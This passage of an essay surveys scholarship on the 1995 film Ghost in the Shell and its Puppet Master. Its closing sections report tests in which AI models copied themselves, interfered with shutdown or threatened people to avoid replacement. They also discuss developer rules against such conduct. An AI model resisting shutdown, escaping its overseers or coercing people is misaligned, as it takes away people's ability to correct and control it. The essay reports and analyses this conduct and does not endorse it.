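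Later scholars have mostly agreed that the film both challenges and reinforces stereotypes of women. In *For Now We See in a Mirror, Dimly* (2022), Aida argues that it confines Kusanagi to the role of a mother paired with the Puppet Master. In *From Wooden Cyborgs to Celluloid Souls*, Christopher Bolton writes that anime's mechanical women can seem both wildly powerful and victimised, and that a film may overturn a stereotype one moment and exploit it the next.

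### Orbaugh on how cyborgs reproduce

Orbaugh (2002), in *Sex and the Single Cyborg*, reads the merger as the answer to how a society of cyborgs could reproduce, a question raised in the film's first minutes. Her evidence begins with Kusanagi's joke about menstruation, which the English dub leaves out. The joke raises the subject of fertility just before viewers learn that Kusanagi's manufactured body cannot bleed.

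The opening credits then show machines assembling Kusanagi's body. Orbaugh observes that nobody can tell whether this is the first time or the thousandth. A human child is born to one mother, at one place and time, and combines the genes of two people, whereas companies and governments can keep producing new bodies for Kusanagi without combining anyone's genes.

Orbaugh argues that the merger offers Kusanagi a way out of this repetition, because she and the Puppet Master combine into something new. Orbaugh takes their reproduction, which is characteristic of living things, as proof that Kusanagi is more than an automaton. This is weak proof, because computer viruses reproduce too. Orbaugh could reply that a virus only copies itself, whereas the merger combines two different parents, but some viruses also change as they spread, and nobody thinks they have minds.

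Orbaugh and Silvio disagree about the same few minutes of film. Silvio focuses on the Puppet Master's words, which he thinks describe a conventional mother and father. Orbaugh looks instead at the image of two female torsos, without arms or legs, that lie side by side and somehow have offspring. To her, this suggests a sexuality that no longer depends on matching male and female bodies. Both descriptions are accurate, because the dialogue is more traditional than the image.

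She is pessimistic about the result. In the film's world, everyone's brain is open to information and surveillance, and she thinks Kusanagi can resist only by abandoning the body altogether. That overstates what happens, because the new being still has a body, which Batou had to buy on the black market, and a brain that a bullet could destroy.

Orbaugh also offers a historical explanation, which she calls the "Frankenstein syndrome", for sympathetic monsters in Japanese fiction. In the nineteenth century, Western powers told the Japanese that they were racially inferior. Japan then mastered Western science, industry and warfare, but in 1919 those powers still refused to put a statement of racial equality in the charter of the League of Nations. Orbaugh compares this with Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), in which the creature learns to speak, hoping people will overlook its appearance,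 but they reject it anyway.

Orbaugh uses the comparison to explain why Japanese writers so often tell stories from the monster's side. The comparison fits the asylum scene even better than it fits the merger. The Puppet Master speaks fluently, knows some biology and argues its case in the officials' own language, and they still treat it as stolen property. In *Beyond Ghost*, Corbett (2009) takes up Orbaugh's idea and says that Japanese stories lack the Western assumption that cyborgs are opposed to humans. That is only half right for this film, because everybody accepts the many cyborgs in Section 9, but no official accepts the one mind that has no human brain.

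### State ownership of bodies

The Japanese state owns Kusanagi's body, and some scholars think this matters more than her gender or her doubts about her ghost. Tong (2019), in *Dis/Corporatization*, argues that her job is a form of forced service because she could not afford to replace what she would have to return if she resigned. In the translation Tong uses, that includes her memories. Tong compares her position with the United Nations' definition of human trafficking, which covers forced labour as well as sexual exploitation and includes cases where someone abuses a person's vulnerability.

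Tong's theory comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that kings had power mainly because they could kill people or spare them, whereas modern states can also keep people alive or leave them to die. Kusanagi illustrates this newer power because the government would not have to execute her if she left. It could ask for the return of its equipment, which she needs to stay alive.

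Tong objects that the film treats human memories as if they were computer files, which people can store, copy and return. She cites the psychologist Robert Epstein, who had a student draw a dollar bill from memory and then draw it again while looking at one. The drawing from memory is always much poorer, and Epstein concludes that brains do not store pictures the way computers do. This is weak support for Tong's objection, because the experiment shows that human memory is patchy, and patchy memories can still be stored. Her stronger objection is that nobody in the film explains how Kusanagi could "give back" a memory.

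The Puppet Master plays only a small part in Tong's account. She introduces it as a villainous hacker and says that it professes to be an artificial intelligence, which it denies. Yet her argument fits the program at least as well as it fits Kusanagi. Section 6 made Project 2501 for a job, gave it no wages and no right to resign, and planned to lock it up when it became aware, whereas Kusanagi agreed to join the police. But only a person can be a victim of forced labour, so Tong's argument would help the program only after somebody had accepted its main claim.

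A more openly political essay, *Contested Utopias*, borrows an idea from the critic Fredric Jameson, who thought that popular entertainment awakens people's wish for a better society and then calms it. According to the essay, the film hints faintly at collective life and then smothers it in individualism. The ending can support this reading, because the being formed when the two minds join walks off alone.

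The film's hint of collective life also reflected its time. In an essay on the film, Freda Freiberg recalls that enthusiasts in the 1990s expected the web to connect people across gender, race and nationality and to end old hierarchies, while critics mourned the loss of face-to-face contact. Such high hopes for the web became rare within a few years.

### A mind of its own or a mirror for Kusanagi

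Most of this scholarship is about Kusanagi. Jones notes that studies of the franchise have concentrated on Oshii's two films and on how she evolves beyond her body. As early as 1996, in a review that Jones quotes, David Chute described the film as "variations on the theme of what's human and what isn't" and thought Oshii had moved the emphasis from politics and technology to one person's sense of her own humanity. An essay published by YIDFF, the Yamagata documentary film festival, similarly contrasts Section 9's hunt for the Puppet Master with Kusanagi's search for what she is.

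The table shows how much room each reading leaves for the Puppet Master's own claim.

| Reading | Evidence it depends on most | The Puppet Master's role |
|---|---|---|
| Silvio on gender | The nudity and the merger | A free, bodiless mind at first, then a father |
| Schaub on voice and body | The torso in the laboratory | A confusion of male and female |
| Orbaugh on reproduction | The opening minutes and the merger | A partner who also wants offspring |
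| Tong on state power | The conversation about resigning | Mostly a villain in the plot |
| *Thirty Years Later* on Christianity | The angel and the Bible verses | A messenger with news of a birth |
| Lozano-Méndez on consciousness | The characters' doubts about themselves | A conscious being among others |

Silvio comes closest to treating the program as somebody in its own right when he calls it a non-human consciousness freed rather than confined by computers. But he discusses the asylum scene's pronouns and camera angle, not the request itself. Lozano-Méndez takes the request seriously. He also argues that, for Oshii, being self-conscious always brings some anxiety, and that each individual has to explore it alone. By that standard the Puppet Master is an uncertain case, because it says it feels incomplete but never sounds worried.

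Nguyen is more interested in where the program lives. She describes the network as a "living tomb" in which information can never die, and suggests that the Buddha was in a sense its architect. This attractive view of ghosts online is hard to reconcile with what the Puppet Master says. It fears that one virus could wipe out every copy of it, and it wants a kind of death that would be impossible if Nguyen were right.

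The mirror reading has support in the script, since the Puppet Master tells Kusanagi that they are mirror images. It also explains why the film spends so long on her doubts. But a reflection has no interests of its own, so a critic who treats the Puppet Master only as Kusanagi's reflection has no reason to ask whether Section 6 wronged it. The asylum request then becomes a plot device for bringing the two of them together.

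### Influence and resemblance

The best-documented influence of *Ghost in the Shell* is on *The Matrix* (1999). The producer Joel Silver has recalled that the Wachowskis showed him the earlier film when they were preparing their own and said, "We wanna do that for real." Both films have sockets in the back of the neck and columns of green characters falling down the screen. This influence has little to do with the Puppet Master, since *The Matrix* is about machines that rule over people, and no machine in it asks a government for protection.

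James Cameron has praised Oshii's film, and critics have compared it with Cameron's *Avatar* (2009) and Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). Neither Cameron's praise nor the critics' comparisons show that Oshii's film influenced either one.

Writers on computer security use the franchise mainly as an illustration. The Association of MBAs' *Tomorrow's Cyberwar* uses it to introduce a discussion of real attacks, which unfold much more slowly. Shirow's characters build defences, probe an enemy's and send viruses during a fight, whereas Stuxnet, the virus discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, would have taken at least three years to prepare. Section 6 worked faster, since Project 2501 was loose on the networks within a year.

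Like Project 2501, Stuxnet was a secret weapon that spread far beyond its target. But it spread by copying itself, as it was designed to do, and did not develop aims of its own.

Maynard, in *The 1995 Anime “Ghost in the Shell” Is More Relevant than Ever*, recommends the film to people thinking about human augmentation and AI, and includes it among twelve science fiction films in a book on technology and social responsibility. He points out that AI research was in a slump when the film appeared. That timing makes the film impressive, but it isn't evidence that any researcher later learned from it. Torrents and Ballús Santacana (2023), in *Anime’s thoughts on artificial minds and gendered bodies*, argue more broadly that people use popular fiction to work out new ideas, not just for entertainment. Their chapter appeared in an academic book on gender in AI and robotics, so anime has at least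 reached people who study real machines.

The film critic Wael Khairy (2025) makes the closest comparison with recent AI, in an essay for the website Ebert founded. A headline about tiny medical robots and immortality reminded him of the Puppet Master's broken torso. He says the character's fear of erasure drives it to evolve, and that real AI now shows "a similar survival instinct", citing reports that an OpenAI model had tried to copy itself to avoid being shut down.

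Khairy has noticed a resemblance, and he suggests at the end that the film may have influenced the future it described, but he offers no engineer, company or experiment as evidence. He also goes further than the reports do when he uses the word "instinct". A model that copies itself in a test may be pursuing a task, imitating stories about AI or following a hint in its instructions. Those stories may include *Ghost in the Shell*, since language models learn from huge collections of text that contain plot summaries and fan discussions. That would be a real influence, though it would be very hard to separate from that of every other story about a machine that wants to live.

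In Japan, the link between the franchise and AI research is more direct, although the publisher arranged it. Kodansha's *The East* (2023), a special feature in the franchise's official magazine, first presents the merger as a symbol of life, data and technology becoming one. It then introduces interviews, including one with the AI researcher Youichiro Miyake about what Eastern thought could offer a field whose assumptions come from Western philosophy and religion.

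Another guest, Keita Nishiyama, a former official who worked on Japan's information policy, uses the Markov blanket to connect life, information and matter. In statistics, a Markov blanket is the set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. Some scientists use this to describe how a living thing keeps itself distinct from its surroundings.

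The idea fits the Puppet Master's remark, in the Japanese dialogue, that life is like a node in the flow of information. It might help define where the program ends and the network begins. But like the remark, it is too broad, because many lifeless things also have boundaries of this sort.

The feature shows that Kodansha thought the merger was a good way to start a conversation about AI and that Miyake was willing to have it, but not that the character shaped his research. Evidence of influence on work about AI rights or AI safety is even weaker. Khairy's comparison is a film critic's observation, and establishing influence would take a researcher's own testimony. Researchers seldom say which films they grew up with, so the lack of such testimony doesn't prove that there was no influence.

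### A refugee or a system out of control

Two readings of the Puppet Master matter most for real AI. The same events can be read as the story of a refugee from a state that made it and wants to confine it, or of a dangerous system that its makers can no longer control.

| Event | A refugee | A system out of control |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves Section 6 | It flees people who plan to isolate it | A hacking tool gets away from its operators |
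| It asks for asylum | It turns to the law for help | It says whatever will keep it out of their hands |
| It enters Kusanagi's mind on the boat | It looks for the one person who might understand it | It breaks into a police officer's brain |
| It merges with her | It finds a place to live | It gains a human partner and disappears |

The readings need different evidence. The program can be a refugee in any moral sense only if it has experiences or interests that other people can harm, but it needs only abilities and a goal to be dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whether or not it feels anything, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. So the Puppet Master could be dangerous even if all its talk of being alive were empty.

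The Puppet Master's crimes give that reading considerable support. The program can rewrite a stranger's memories, shows no remorse, and keeps entering people's minds after it has stopped taking orders. Officials who gave it network access because it spoke well would put other people's brains at enormous risk.

But the phrase "out of control" wrongly suggests that the program was safe before it escaped. If Ishikawa is right, the attack on the interpreter served the ministry, and the refuse collector lost his memories while Section 6 was still getting what it wanted from the program. The escape transferred control of an already dangerous program from Nakamura to the program itself. People who read the story as a warning about AI sometimes forget that the program's human operators had already used it to commit crimes and hidden them from the rest of the government.

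The refugee reading has the opposite fault, because it focuses on the Puppet Master's suffering and neglects its victims. A person can flee real persecution and still be dangerous, so officials may have good reason to detain them without handing them back.

### What developers reported and promised in 2025 and 2026

Real AI systems have done things that look a little like the Puppet Master's escape, mostly in tests. Developers and outside evaluators have put models in invented situations where the models learn that someone plans to replace them or shut them down. Some models then tried to copy themselves to another computer, interfered with the shutdown or threatened the person responsible. The computers and people were usually part of the test, and the testers had often left the model few other ways to reach its goal.

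As with the program in the 2026 series, nobody programmed these models to protect themselves. The behaviour came out of training, for reasons that researchers still dispute. Like the behaviour of Russell's robot, it doesn't show that the machine minds being switched off.

Developers have responded mainly by trying to keep people in charge. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids them to treat self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as a goal in itself. Anthropic, in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), tells its Claude models to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, even over ethics when the two conflict. Anthropic explains that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it.

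A Project 2501 that followed this constitution could have refused to attack the interpreter and told Nakamura that the order was wrong, but it could not have escaped through the networks or entered Kusanagi's brain. Under the constitution, Claude should stop helping if the company itself is guilty of extreme misconduct, but even then it should not deceive people, escape or resist being shut down.

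This rule would have been terrible for the Puppet Master, which would have had to wait quietly while Section 6 isolated it or, in the 2026 series, removed its personality. Anthropic accepts that its approach may lead to harms of this kind. The argument for accepting them is that nobody can yet check an AI's judgement well enough. If an AI may escape whenever it decides that its makers are wicked, a deluded or dishonest AI may escape too, and it will give the same reasons. The Puppet Master is a good example of the problem, because it was right about Section 6 and still did not ask Kusanagi before using her voice.

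Some developers have also begun to consider what they might owe their models. Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare in 2025, gave some of its models the ability to end abusive conversations, and promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the models it releases. Its constitution for Claude says that Claude's moral status is deeply uncertain. Nakamura planned to erase the part of Project 2501 that had become somebody, whereas a company that keeps a model's weights can later decide to run it again.

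Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. He worried that people would believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights, model welfare and even AI citizenship. He would presumably have sided with the officials in the laboratory, though he would have blamed Section 6 for building something that could hold such a conversation.

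The welfare measures differ from asylum in who makes the decision. Anthropic wrote its own promises and can revise them. The Puppet Master went to a different office instead of asking Section 6 for better treatment, because it wanted somebody other than its maker to judge the case.
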